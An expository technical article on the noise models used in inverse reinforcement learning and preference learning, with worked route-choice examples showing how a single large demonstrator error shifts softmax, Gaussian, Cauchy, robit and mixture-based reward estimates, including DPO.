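# Rare large errors in demonstrations and the noise model used to infer a reward

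## Inferring a reward from imperfect actions

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants from what they do. A learner, usually a computer program, observes the actions of a demonstrator, which may be a person or another agent, and looks for a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, under which those actions make sense. People slip, misjudge and get distracted, so hardly any plausible reward function makes every observed action the best one available. The learner therefore needs an assumption about how demonstrators err, called a noise model. This assumption matters most for rare, large errors. A single such error can outweigh many good actions if the noise model treats it as almost impossible, but it has little effect if the model allows for occasional errors of any size.

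To find out what drivers care about in a route, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Each trip is a demonstration. They described a route by 22 counts, such as the miles of interstate or local road in it and the number of left turns. The reward of a route is a weighted sum of those counts, and the learner has to find the weights. In the fitted model, each extra road segment, however short, lowered a route's reward as much as 1.4 extra seconds of driving would.

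The action value (Q-value) of a turn at a junction is the total reward the driver gets from taking it and then driving as well as possible to the destination. A turn towards a jammed bridge can have a very low Q-value even if the first hundred metres are pleasant.

Now take invented numbers. The highway takes 20 minutes, the side streets take 24, and the driver uses the side streets. Perhaps only time counts, in which case this was a four-minute mistake. Or perhaps the driver dislikes highways enough to give up eight minutes to avoid one, and the side streets were better by the equivalent of four minutes. To weigh these two reward functions the learner needs the likelihood of the action under each, meaning the probability of seeing it if that reward function were the true one. Suppose drivers pick a route that is four minutes worse 12% of the time. The likelihood is then 0.12 if only time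 counts and 0.88 if the driver dislikes highways. Bayes' theorem combines it with the learner's prior belief:

P(reward | action) ∝ P(action | reward) × P(reward)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the learner's belief after the observation. With equal priors, the posterior probability of a dislike of highways is 88%, and it rises to 98% after a second trip through the side streets. Ramachandran and Amir gave the problem this form in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), with a posterior over whole reward functions instead of a single best guess.

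Everything in that calculation hangs on the 12%, and on what the 12% turns into when the worse route is 20 minutes slower.

### Three noise models for two options

The stakes, Δ, are the difference in value, under the true reward, between the best option and the one it is compared with. A noise model for two options is a formula for the probability of picking the worse one.

Softmax choice, or Boltzmann rationality, gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × value). The rationality coefficient β says how sharply choices follow value. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the demonstrator approaches perfection. With two options,

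P(error) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)).

In the epsilon-random model the demonstrator picks the best option except on a share ε of occasions, when the choice is uniformly random. Half of those random choices land on the better option anyway, so

P(error) = ε / 2,

and the stakes do not appear at all.

Gaussian perturbation adds normally distributed noise to the two values before the demonstrator compares them. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the difference, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution,

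P(error) = Φ(−Δ/σ).

The table below sets all three so that a four-minute gap produces an error 12% of the time, and then changes the gap.

| Stakes Δ | Softmax (β = 0.5 per minute) | Gaussian (σ = 3.4 minutes) | Epsilon-random (ε = 0.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 38% | 38% | 12% |
| 4 minutes | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 8 minutes | 1.8% | 0.9% | 12% |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 22,000 | about 1 in 500 million | 12% |

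When two routes differ by eight minutes or less, it would take many trips to tell softmax from Gaussian perturbation. At 20 minutes, their probabilities differ by a factor of more than 20,000. The epsilon-random column looks wrong for small differences, since real drivers surely confuse near-equal routes more often than very unequal ones.

Softmax and Gaussian perturbation are the same idea with different noise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form, which economists call a random-utility model. The demonstrator perceives each option's value plus a random disturbance and picks whichever option looks best. Normal disturbances give Gaussian perturbation, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Disturbances from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random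 draws, give softmax exactly, because the difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows the logistic curve 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) puts both in one family, where the probability of preferring an option is F(gap/σ) for some symmetric cumulative curve F. Under softmax, β corresponds to 1/σ.

β therefore carries units. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities as they were, and for this reason Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a learner cannot identify β from choices alone. It needs some calibration task whose rewards it already knows.

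The random-utility reading also implies that errors come from misjudging the options. Under this reading, a driver who takes a route that is 20 minutes slower must have misjudged the routes by 20 minutes. But a driver can also miss an exit while talking to a passenger, without misjudging the routes at all. Epsilon-random choice crudely describes this kind of error, which doesn't depend on comparing values.

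With more than two options, the learner must also decide what the options are. Ziebart and colleagues apply softmax to whole routes, while Ramachandran and Amir apply it to single actions through their Q-values. If two of three equally good routes share their first road, softmax over routes gives each route a probability of one third. Softmax over actions has the driver choose between the two first roads, so it gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. On trips held out from training, the route-based version predicted at least 90% of the distance correctly in 53.0% of cases, compared with 50.4% for the action-based version. The two versions hardly differ on large errors, because in both, a route or turn that adds 20 minutes is less probable than the best one by a factor of exp(−20β).

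Some actions are not choices from a list. A driver's speed or position in the lane is a number, and the usual model there says that the observed action a equals the best action a* plus normal noise with standard deviation s. The negative log-likelihood is then

(a − a*)² / (2s²) + constant,

so fitting the reward by maximum likelihood means minimising squared error. Shah and colleagues use the same Gaussian noise for numerical ratings. Softmax leads to the identical formula if value falls off quadratically around the best action, as V(a*) − k(a − a*)²/2, with variance 1/(βk). Where value has another shape the equivalence breaks down, and Gaussian noise on the action tracks the size of the deviation and ignores the harm. Half a metre of drift is then just as improbable on an empty plain as beside a cliff.

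### Why softmax became the default

Part of the answer is convenience. Ramachandran and Amir say their exponential likelihood satisfies their assumptions and "is easy to reason with". One of those assumptions is that the expert is trying to maximise reward. As an example of what this excludes, they give an expert who explores with an epsilon-greedy policy, which is close to the epsilon-random model. Kaufmann and colleagues call the closed formula a particularly compelling reason, because it also gives a closed formula for the gradient.

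A second argument comes from mathematical psychology. Duncan Luce's choice axiom of 1959 requires the ratio between the probabilities of two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. It follows that each option has a positive desirability v, and its probability is v divided by the sum of v over all options. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces softmax back to this rule and shows that the exponential comes from a further assumption, that v equals exp(reward). The axiom alone also allows a desirability that levels off above zero for very bad options, and a demonstrator with such a desirability would make large errors at a steady rate. The constant ratio is itself questionable. In an experiment from the same paper, people chose between two routes across a grid, one passing an obstacle on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% chose the left. When two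 near-copies of the right-hand route were added, softmax predicted that 23% would choose the left, but 41% did. All of the routes were about equally good, so the experiment doesn't test large errors, but it does show that a rule for distinct options can predict poorly when applied to trajectories.

The most principled argument is the one from maximum entropy. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start from a demonstrator who does well enough on average, falling short of the best possible reward r_max by an expected amount s. Many distributions over choices c satisfy that. The principle of maximum entropy recommends the most spread-out one, on the ground that any other would build in information the learner does not have. So the learner maximises the entropy

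−Σ p(c) log p(c), subject to Σ p(c) r(c) = r_max − s and Σ p(c) = 1.

The constraint on reward has Lagrange multiplier β, and the constraint that the probabilities sum to one has multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero gives −log p(c) − 1 + βr(c) + λ = 0, so p(c) ∝ exp(βr(c)), which is softmax. β falls as the allowed shortfall s grows. Ziebart and colleagues had reached the same exponential form with a slightly different constraint, which required the model's average route features to match those of the drivers.

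Jeon and colleagues conclude that softmax models such a demonstrator without adding any other assumptions. This is right in the technical sense of the maximum entropy principle. But the derivation constrains only the average loss from errors, so it supports softmax only for a learner who knows nothing about rare large errors. Two drivers might each lose a minute per trip on average, one through small misjudgements every day and the other by losing an hour on every sixtieth trip and driving perfectly in between. Both satisfy the same constraint, so both get the same β. A learner who knew that a share q of trips end in a large error could add that as a second constraint. Maximum entropy would then give a different distribution, in which the options that count as large errors keep a total probability of q however bad they are.

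None of these arguments was meant to describe such errors, and the early evidence was poorly suited to revealing them. Ziebart and colleagues discarded roughly 30% of their trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, and to save computation they fitted the model within a class of reasonably good routes. Both steps are sensible for predicting routes, but the discarded trips may well have included some in which a driver missed an exit and circled back.

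### Light tails, heavy tails and contamination

The relevant difference between the noise models is how fast the probability of an error falls as its cost, Δ, grows. Noise is light-tailed if that probability falls exponentially or faster, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly. Softmax is light-tailed, but only just. For large Δ, P(error) is close to exp(−βΔ), so each additional minute divides it by the same factor. Gaussian perturbation has an even lighter tail, roughly exp(−Δ²/(2σ²)), because Δ is squared. The epsilon-random model is the extreme heavy-tailed case, since the probability doesn't fall at all as Δ grows.

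Other noise models fall in between. If the noise in the difference follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with very long tails, the probability of an error falls in proportion to 1/Δ when Δ is large. If the distribution is scaled to give the same 12% at four minutes, the probability is about 2.5% at 20 minutes and half that at 40.

Ordinary data provide little evidence about which tail is correct, because most choices involve modest stakes, where the curves nearly coincide, and the informative events are by definition rare. The difficulty also arises in theory. Shah and colleagues had to assume a bound on the quality scores in advance, since without one the worst-case estimation error grows without limit. They connect this with the difficulty of estimating very small probabilities.

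A learner can also leave the light-tailed model in place for ordinary behaviour and add a second source of actions. This is the contamination model, which statisticians associate with Peter Huber:

P(a | R) = (1 − ε) × P_main(a | R) + ε × G(a)

Here R is the reward function, P_main is the main noise model, and G is the distribution of the remaining share ε of the data, which might come from distraction, a GPS fault, or another person at the wheel. If P_main always picks the best option and G is uniform, the formula reduces to the epsilon-random model. If P_main is softmax and G is uniform, an error still becomes less likely the more reward it loses, but its probability never falls below a fixed minimum. With two options and ε = 0.05, that minimum is 2.5%. Kaufmann and colleagues note that Huber's model resembles an early preference-learning system that assumed random answers 10% of the time.

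The formula does not require G to be uniform, or even known, but much of the difficulty in using it is justifying any claim about G.

### Comparisons and direct preference optimization

People also reveal their preferences by comparing things. A passenger who sees two routes on a screen and taps one has made a choice between two options, and Jeon and colleagues treat it in just that way. In their account a demonstration is a choice from the large, unstated set of everything the person could have done, and a comparison is a choice from an explicit set of two. Softmax for a comparison is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

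P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

Most applications fix β at 1, since rescaling the reward has the same effect as changing β. The learner fits r by maximising the product of these probabilities over all recorded comparisons. A large error here is a preference for the far worse option. In the data, it looks the same as a flipped label, which is a comparison recorded the wrong way round.

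Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, fits a reward model to comparisons like these and then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the two steps. It starts from the usual training goal of high reward minus a penalty, with weight κ, for drifting away from a reference model π_ref. Under the best policy for that goal, the probability of answer y to prompt x, π(y | x), is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/κ). Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = κ log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. The Bradley-Terry formula can then be written using probabilities that the two language models can compute, and training maximises it directly, with no separate reward model. (Papers on DPO usually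 write β for the penalty weight κ, which can be confused with the rationality coefficient.) Kaufmann and colleagues observe that learning a policy straight from feedback was rare for a long time and has gained renewed interest mainly in the fine-tuning of language models. DPO still assumes that the errors of the people who label the data follow the logistic curve, with its light tail.

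## How far one large error moves the estimate

Suppose a driver who cares only about time chooses between two routes 200 times. In 100 of these choices, the quicker route saves four minutes, and the driver takes it 88 times. In the other 100, it saves 40 minutes. The learner estimates θ, the value to this driver of saving four minutes, so the stakes are θ in the first group and 10θ in the second. In one possible record, the driver takes the quicker route in all 100 high-stakes choices. A second record is identical except that the driver once takes the route that is 40 minutes slower.

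The numbers are invented, but the 12% error rate at four minutes matches the earlier route example. The learner uses maximum likelihood, so it picks the θ that makes the record most probable. Every model has a noise scale of 1 (β = 1 for softmax, σ = 1 for Gaussian perturbation), so θ is the value of four minutes relative to the noise. A high θ can therefore mean that the driver either cares a lot about time or rarely makes errors.

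### The estimates under four noise models

Softmax is the easiest case to do by hand. Write p(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) for the probability of choosing correctly at stakes u. The log-likelihood of the record without the large error is

88 log p(θ) + 12 log p(−θ) + 100 log p(10θ),

and it is highest where its derivative is zero:

88 − 100 p(θ) + 1000 p(−10θ) = 0.

The last term, which comes from the high-stakes choices, is about 0.000002 at the solution, so p(θ) = 0.88 and θ = log(0.88/0.12) = 1.99. The 100 correct high-stakes choices barely change the estimate, because a driver with θ = 1.99 would get them right anyway.

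In the other record, one log p(10θ) turns into log p(−10θ), and the condition becomes

78 − 100 p(θ) + 1000 p(−10θ) = 0,

which gives θ = 1.27. The only difference is that 88 has become 78. One error at stakes 10θ therefore does exactly what ten more errors at stakes θ would have done. The reason is that a softmax estimate depends on the record only through the total value of the chosen options, so each error counts in proportion to its cost.

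The other models need a numerical solution. The table below gives the estimate without and with the large error, first for high stakes of 10θ and then for 30θ, where the wrong route adds two hours. In the Cauchy model, the heavy-tailed one introduced earlier, the probability of a large error falls as 1/Δ. The last model is softmax with 2% of the choices made at random.

| Noise model | High stakes of 10θ | Fall | High stakes of 30θ | Fall |
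|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.17 → 0.37 | 69% | 1.17 → 0.09 | 92% |
| Softmax | 1.99 → 1.27 | 36% | 1.99 → 0.33 | 83% |
| Cauchy | 2.81 → 2.58 | 8% | 2.62 → 2.40 | 8% |
| Softmax with 2% random choices | 2.07 → 2.07 | 0% | 2.07 → 2.07 | 0% |

Only the falls are comparable between rows. The levels differ because a scale of 1 gives each noise distribution a different width. A standard logistic curve, for instance, is wider than a standard normal one, so θ must be larger to produce the same 12% of errors.

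Each fitted θ also implies an error rate at four minutes. After the error at 10θ, the Gaussian model predicts that the driver gets 36% of the four-minute choices wrong and softmax predicts 22%, compared with 12% in the record. The fit to the 100 ordinary choices is bad because the estimate of θ moved to make the one large error more probable.

If the noise model is true, lowering the estimate of θ is the right response to the error. Under softmax, the probability of taking the route that is 40 minutes slower is about 1 in 450 million with θ = 1.99 and about 1 in 300,000 with θ = 1.27. Under Gaussian noise with θ = 1.17, it is about 1 in 3 × 10³¹. Few people would believe, after seeing only 200 choices, that a driver misses the right exit less than once in 450 million trips.

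Under the Cauchy model, the same error is unremarkable. At θ = 2.81, the model gives an error at 10θ a probability of 1.1%, so we would expect about one in 100 such choices. The low-stakes choices alone would put θ at 2.53. The perfect record raised the estimate above 2.53 because it contained fewer large errors than the model predicts, and the single error lowers the estimate most of the way back.

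### Why the tail of the noise decides

The pattern in the table comes from a single derivative. Let F(−u) be the probability of an error at stakes u, and f the density of the noise. One error at stakes xθ adds log F(−xθ) to the log-likelihood, and its derivative with respect to θ is

−x f(xθ) / F(−xθ).

*On a class of binary regression models and their robust estimation* (Hayashi and Eguchi, 2025) gives this formula for any noise distribution with a density. The minus sign means that the error pulls θ down, and the size of the expression is the strength of that pull. The rest of the record pulls θ up, and the estimate is the value at which the two pulls balance.

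For Gaussian noise, the ratio f(u)/F(−u) is close to u when u is large, so the pull is about x²θ. For softmax, the ratio approaches 1, so the pull is about x. If the tail follows a power law, F(−u) is close to C/u^ν for constants C and ν, and log F(−xθ) is close to log C − ν log x − ν log θ. The stakes x appear only in a term without θ, so the derivative with respect to θ is about −ν/θ however large x becomes. Finally, if a share ε of choices is random and the rest follow softmax, F(−u) cannot fall below ε/2 while its slope keeps shrinking, so the pull goes to zero roughly as (2/ε) x exp(−xθ).

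| Noise model | P(error) at very high stakes xθ | Downward pull on θ | Pull at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | roughly exp(−x²θ²/2) | x²θ | 118 |
| Softmax | exp(−xθ) | x | 10 |
| Power law with exponent ν | C/(xθ)^ν | ν/θ | 0.36 (Cauchy, ν = 1) |
| Softmax with random share ε | ε/2 | goes to zero | 0.000001 (ε = 0.02) |

The last column uses the θ that each model infers from the record without the error. For comparison, one ordinary error at stakes θ has a pull of 0.88 under softmax.

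To turn a pull into a change in the estimate, statisticians divide it by the curvature of the log-likelihood, which measures how strongly the rest of the data constrain θ. The result is the influence function, the rate at which the estimate changes as a small share of contaminating data is added. *Robust and Sparse Regression via γ-divergence* (2016) shows that the bias is approximately the share of outliers times the influence function. This approximation works well when the change is small. In the two-stakes example, it predicts a fall of 0.24 for the Cauchy model, and the actual fall is 0.23. For softmax it predicts 0.95, and the actual fall is 0.73. For Gaussian noise it predicts 3.1, which is more than the whole estimate, and the actual fall is 0.81. It overestimates the fall because the pull weakens as θ shrinks, and the calculation uses only the pull at the starting point. The influence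 function is a good guide to which errors matter, but refitting the model without an error is a safer way to find out how much it matters.

An estimator is redescending if an observation's influence on it falls to zero as the observation becomes more extreme. Softmax with a constant share of random choices has this property in the two-stakes example. With ε = 0.02, the pull of an error is about 0.8 at stakes θ, reaches a maximum of about 1.2 near 2θ, and falls to 0.1 at 4θ. An error that loses eight minutes therefore moves the estimate far more than one that loses 40.

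With a power-law tail, a large error's influence is bounded, meaning that it cannot exceed some fixed size, but it is not redescending, because it doesn't fade to zero as the error grows. *Robustness against outliers in ordinal response model via divergence approach* (Momozaki and Nakagawa, 2022) studies ratings on an ordered scale, where the rater perceives a value plus noise and reports the band it falls in. It shows that, under maximum likelihood, the influence on the weights is unbounded with normal or logistic noise but bounded with noise from a Student-t distribution, a family of bell curves with power-law tails. It also proves that no noise distribution makes maximum likelihood redescending in this model.

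A constant error rate escapes their theorem because it does not correspond to any ordinary noise distribution. As the stakes grow, the probability that finite noise reverses a comparison has to approach zero, and here it stops at ε/2. (With only two options, some ordinary distributions do slip through. If the error probability fell as slowly as 1/log Δ, the influence would eventually vanish, but raising the stakes from 10θ to a million θ would only cut it to about a fifth.)

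#### A power-law tail that resembles softmax

The Cauchy distribution is an extreme case of the Student-t distribution, with ν = 1, and its curve differs from softmax even at modest stakes. If softmax is adequate for ordinary choices, the learner can use a larger ν. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) describes this option, the robit model, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative curve of a Student-t distribution. The paper credits the model to Chuanhai Liu's 2004 work and calls it more robust to flipped labels than the logistic and normal curves. With ν at about 7, the robit model closely approximates logistic regression, according to *Parameter Expansion and Efficient Inference* (2011).

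In the two-stakes example, a robit model with ν = 7 gives θ = 1.28 without the large error. One error at 10θ (40 minutes) lowers the estimate by about a sixth, to 1.07, and one at 30θ (two hours) lowers it to 1.06. The softmax estimate falls by 36% and 83% in the same two cases. The two models nearly coincide on the low-stakes choices, but in percentage terms the softmax estimate falls about twice as much as the robit estimate with the 40-minute error and about five times as much with the two-hour one.

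One large error's pull on the estimate is limited to ν/θ, so the pull can gradually strengthen as ν increases. As ν goes to infinity, the robit model becomes the Gaussian perturbation model.

### How far down the estimate can go

Under softmax, the low-stakes choices exert an upward pull of 88 − 100 p(θ) on the estimate. For non-negative θ, this pull is largest at θ = 0, where it equals 38. An error at stakes above 38θ pulls downward more strongly than that. The other 99 high-stakes choices then keep θ above zero, but they start to have a noticeable effect only once θ is so low that the model no longer predicts them with near certainty. With high stakes of 100θ, the estimate is 0.05, and the model predicts that the driver gets 49% of the four-minute choices wrong.

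Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, proved that this is how logistic regression fails in general. Adding outliers to a data set in which the two labels overlap can drive the estimated weights to zero, and two suitably placed outliers per weight are always enough. It can never drive the weights to infinity, contrary to an earlier claim. The harmful outliers, which the paper calls bad leverage points, combine extreme features with the wrong label, as a large error in a high-stakes choice does.

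Croux and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 39 measurements from a medical experiment, in which the volume and rate of an inhaled breath predict whether blood vessels in the skin constrict. The fitted weights are 5.2 and 4.6. The researchers then added a fortieth observation and moved it along a line through the data. It had no effect on the weights when it was far out on the side where its label agreed with the model, but far out on the other side it pulled both weights towards zero, and the share of correctly classified observations fell close to 50%, no better than guessing. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) finds the same asymmetry by plotting the influence function, which goes to zero when an extreme observation has the expected label and grows large when it doesn't. In reward inference, a demonstrator therefore cannot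 make up for one catastrophic choice with a long run of correct choices at the same stakes, because the correct ones have almost no influence on a softmax learner's estimate.

Croux and colleagues warn that standard errors can fail to reveal this kind of problem, because they grow when estimates grow towards infinity but not when estimates shrink to zero. In the two-stakes example, the standard error falls from 0.31 to 0.24 after the error at 10θ. An approximate 95% interval around the new estimate of 1.27 runs from 0.8 to 1.7, which excludes the earlier estimate of 1.99. The output looks like a slightly more precise measurement of a driver who cares less about time. Comparing error rates at low stakes would reveal the problem, since the predicted rate is 22% and the observed rate is 12%.

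Classification accuracy is also a poor way to detect that errors have moved the estimate. Hayashi and Eguchi simulated data sets of 400 observations in which they redrew up to about 20% of the labels from a model with reversed weights. Even at 20%, maximum likelihood's test accuracy was at most 0.13 percentage points below that of the best robust estimator. This is partly because no feature value went beyond 3 in either direction, so there were no extreme stakes. Accuracy also depends only on which option the model ranks higher, which does not change when all the weights shrink by the same factor. In the route example too, every positive θ ranks the quicker route first. The size of θ matters when the learner has to trade time against something else or predict how often the driver will choose badly.

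#### Bounded influence in direct preference optimization

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) seems at first to contradict the table of pulls. In the table, the pull under softmax grows with x. The paper studies DPO, which uses the softmax model for comparisons, and lists its influence as bounded. As a flipped label becomes more extreme, its influence approaches a nonzero constant.

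The two results describe different limits. In DPO, the gradient from one comparison is a weight between 0 and 1 multiplied by a vector that describes how the language model's parameters affect the log-probabilities of the two answers. A flipped label can raise the weight to at most 1. Fujisawa and colleagues let the reward gap grow but assume the vector is bounded, so the product stays bounded. In the route example, the corresponding vector is x, the number of four-minute units at stake, which grows with the gap. An error's influence on a softmax learner therefore levels off if the comparison looks extreme only because the current model is very confident about it, but not if the two options also differ more and more in their features.

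The two analyses agree on redescending. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO and the four variants they examine, most of them designed to be robust, all lack this property, and they propose a different loss that has it.

### What a constant error rate gives up

The epsilon-random model on its own is even less sensitive to the large error than the mixture, but it also learns much less. Under this model the driver takes the better route with probability 1 − ε/2 at any stakes. The record with the large error contains 187 correct choices and 13 wrong ones, and for every positive θ its likelihood is

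(1 − ε/2)¹⁸⁷ × (ε/2)¹³.

θ does not appear in the formula. A driver who would pay a fortune to save four minutes and one who barely minds losing them are equally good explanations. A negative θ, which would mean that the driver likes to lose time, swaps the two exponents and makes the record absurdly improbable, so the learner does find out the sign. The best-fitting ε is 13%, twice the overall share of wrong choices.

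With more than one reward weight, the learner can infer somewhat more from this model. Each choice between saving time and avoiding highways indicates which side of some exchange rate the driver falls on, and the learner can estimate the ratio between the weights by finding the exchange rate that leaves the fewest choices unexplained. But the model treats a near-tie and a difference of 40 minutes as equally strong evidence, and it can't use the most informative regularity in a softmax-like demonstrator's choices, which is that errors become rarer as the stakes rise.

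The mixture of softmax and random choices keeps that information. In the example, the 12 errors at low stakes determine θ through the softmax part, and the random part accounts for the error at high stakes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same mixture to language models' choices between pairs of items. It models some comparisons as fair coin flips and the rest with the Bradley-Terry model.

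The mixture's estimate of 2.07 is slightly higher than the 1.99 from pure softmax, because it attributes one of the 12 low-stakes errors to chance. The assumed share of random choices has little effect on how well the mixture limits the influence of a large error. If the learner assumed one random choice in a million instead of one in 50, an error at 10θ would still leave the estimate at 1.99, since even that rate is hundreds of times the probability of such an error under softmax.

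### When the learner fits β as well

So far θ has absorbed the rationality coefficient, β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimate β in a calibration phase. They give a person a known reward function, ask for feedback according to it, and pick the β that makes the feedback most probable.

Suppose the 200 route choices are such a calibration, and saving four minutes is known to be worth exactly 1. The equations are the same as before, with β in place of θ. The estimate of β falls from 1.99 to 1.27 after one error at ten times the ordinary stakes, and to 0.33 after one at thirty times. Softmax uses a single β for every choice, so it can fit a large error only by lowering β everywhere, which means treating the driver as more careless in every choice. The predicted error rate at four minutes rises from 12% to 22% in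 the first case and to 42% in the second, although the driver's behaviour at four minutes is the same in all the records.

The low β then weakens the learner's later inferences. Suppose the learner must infer which of two new options the driver prefers, given that their values differ by 1. Each time the driver chooses an option, the odds in favour of that option are multiplied by exp(β). Starting from even odds, reaching 1000 to 1 takes four consistent choices with β = 1.99, six with β = 1.27 and 21 with β = 0.33.

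One large error moves the estimate more when the calibration set is small. Ghosal and colleagues used 20 pieces of feedback per person, five for each of four known reward functions. In an invented record of that size, a driver makes ten choices at stakes of 1, nine of them right, and ten at stakes of 10. The estimate of β is 2.20 if all the high-stakes choices are right and 0.26 if one is wrong.

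Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In their simulations, where demonstrators did follow softmax, assuming too high a β damaged the inferred reward much more than assuming too low a β, and they advise erring on the low side. Lowering β after one large error is therefore at least a move in the safer direction, but it discounts all the other choices as well. The mixture with 2% random choices stays at β = 2.07 in the 200-choice calibration and discounts only the choice that looks like a slip.

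### When actions are continuous

With light-tailed noise, one large error can also distort the estimate when the demonstrator produces a number instead of choosing from a list, but here the estimate moves towards the error rather than towards zero. Suppose a learner is estimating the best action a*, the steering angle that a driver's reward favours on a particular bend. The driver takes the bend nine times, with angles of 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12 degrees. On the tenth pass the driver sneezes, and the log records 60 degrees.

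With normal noise of standard deviation s, the maximum-likelihood estimate of a* is the average of the commands. The one large error moves it from 10 to 15 degrees, well beyond any command the driver gave on the nine ordinary passes. A command at distance r from a* pulls on the estimate with strength r/s², which grows without limit as r increases. If the logged command were 110 degrees, the estimate would be 20. The estimated standard deviation of the noise also grows, from 1.2 degrees to 15, so the learner again infers that the driver is careless.

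A Student-t distribution changes the pull on a* to

(ν + 1) r / (νs² + r²),

where s is now the scale of the t distribution. For small deviations this grows in proportion to r, much as under normal noise. For large ones it shrinks in proportion to 1/r. With ν = 3, and with s fitted too, the ten commands give a* = 10.02 degrees. Moving the outlier from 60 to 110 degrees gives 10.01. The farther away the outlier is, the less it moves the estimate of a*, so the Student-t fit is redescending for the best action.

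Under the Student-t model, an outlier keeps its influence on the noise scale however far out it lies, so the estimate of the scale is not redescending. The fitted s rises from 0.96 to 1.32 with the outlier at 60 degrees, and to 1.33 with the outlier at 110. Far from the centre, the Student-t density is proportional to s^ν / r^(ν+1), where r is the deviation. When different values of s are compared, r cancels, but the factor s^ν remains and favours larger values. *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression* (2022) proves a result of this kind for regression, in which each outlier leaves behind a power of the noise scale, and calls the model partially robust. The pull of ν/θ in the route example is the same effect. There θ measured value relative to the noise, so it corresponded to 1/s, and the pull towards a larger noise scale made θ smaller.

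According to *A New Bayesian Approach to Robustness Against Outliers in Linear Regression* (2016), the Student-t distribution is the most popular Bayesian remedy for outliers, but it protects the noise scale less well than the other parameters. The paper also notes that any such protection reduces precision somewhat when the noise is normal. The remaining effect on s is harmless if the learner only needs the best steering angle, but it does harm if the learner then uses s to decide how much to trust the driver's next command.

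## When a wrong noise model changes the learned reward

In the two-stakes example, the record was short and a single number θ had to fit every choice. Now give the learner unlimited data and a separate value for each option in every state. The demonstrator is epsilon-random with ε = 0.02, and so picks the better of two options 99% of the time, whatever the stakes. The learner assumes softmax with β = 1 and looks for the gap Δ that reproduces this frequency:

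1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)) = 0.99, which gives Δ = log(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6.

The inferred reward gap between the right and wrong action is 4.6 in every state, so the learned reward treats a wrong turn that adds ten seconds to the trip as being as bad as a wrong turn onto a railway line.

The learner still ranks the options correctly when each state has two, but with more it correctly identifies only the best one. With four options, for example, the demonstrator takes the best one 98.5% of the time and each of the others 0.5% of the time. The learner then places all three of the others 5.3 below the best, so its ranking doesn't separate the second-best from the worst.

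Comparing the model's predictions with the data would not reveal the problem, because the fit is perfect. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) points out that any policy in which every action has a positive probability is the softmax of some Q-function, and that every Q-function belongs to some reward function. Here, one such reward function rewards copying the demonstrator, giving 0 for the demonstrator's usual action in each state and −4.6 for any other action. An agent that sticks to the usual actions receives no later penalties, so the Q-values are also 0 and −4.6.

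### What the learned reward is still good for

An agent that repeats the same task under the same conditions only needs to know the best action in each state, so an inaccurate reward can still serve it well if it leaves those actions unchanged. *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards*, a bachelor's thesis (Perdikis, 2023), illustrates this on a 5×5 grid. A maximum entropy learner inferred a reward from 200 simulated demonstrations in which each step was random with a fixed probability. When that probability was 0.7, agents that followed the inferred reward still reached the goal in 98 of 100 runs. At 0.8 they reached it in 83, and the inferred rewards differed from those learned from clean demonstrations by about 120% on average. The grid contained no traps, so the thesis doesn't test what happens when some errors are catastrophic.

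The learned reward can lead to bad trade-offs. Suppose an agent must choose between a plan with one catastrophic mistake and a plan with two trivial ones. Under the learned reward, the first plan loses 4.6 and the second loses 9.2, so the agent picks the first. It would also give up as much reward to halve the risk of a ten-second detour as to halve the risk of ending up on the railway.

The learned reward can also fail when the environment changes. If a bridge closes, a reward for copying the demonstrator still favours the turn towards it, while other reward functions that fit the data equally well would favour a detour. Skalse and Abate show that if the learner considers every possible reward function, none of the standard noise models guarantees the right optimal policy after a change in the dynamics or the discount rate, even when the model is correct. A learner that must handle new roads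 therefore has to restrict the reward functions it considers, for example to a penalty per minute plus a penalty per mile. It then depends on getting the sizes of those penalties right.

### Which departures from softmax preserve the best policy

The epsilon-random demonstrator is one case of a general theorem in the 2023 paper. Suppose the demonstrator gives every action a positive probability, and the optimal actions are always exactly the most probable ones. A softmax learner with unlimited data then finds a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The converse also holds: if a demonstrator would break this rule under some reward function, the guarantee fails. (The demand for positive probabilities is mostly technical, since most sensible algorithms would treat an action that never occurs as a rare one.)

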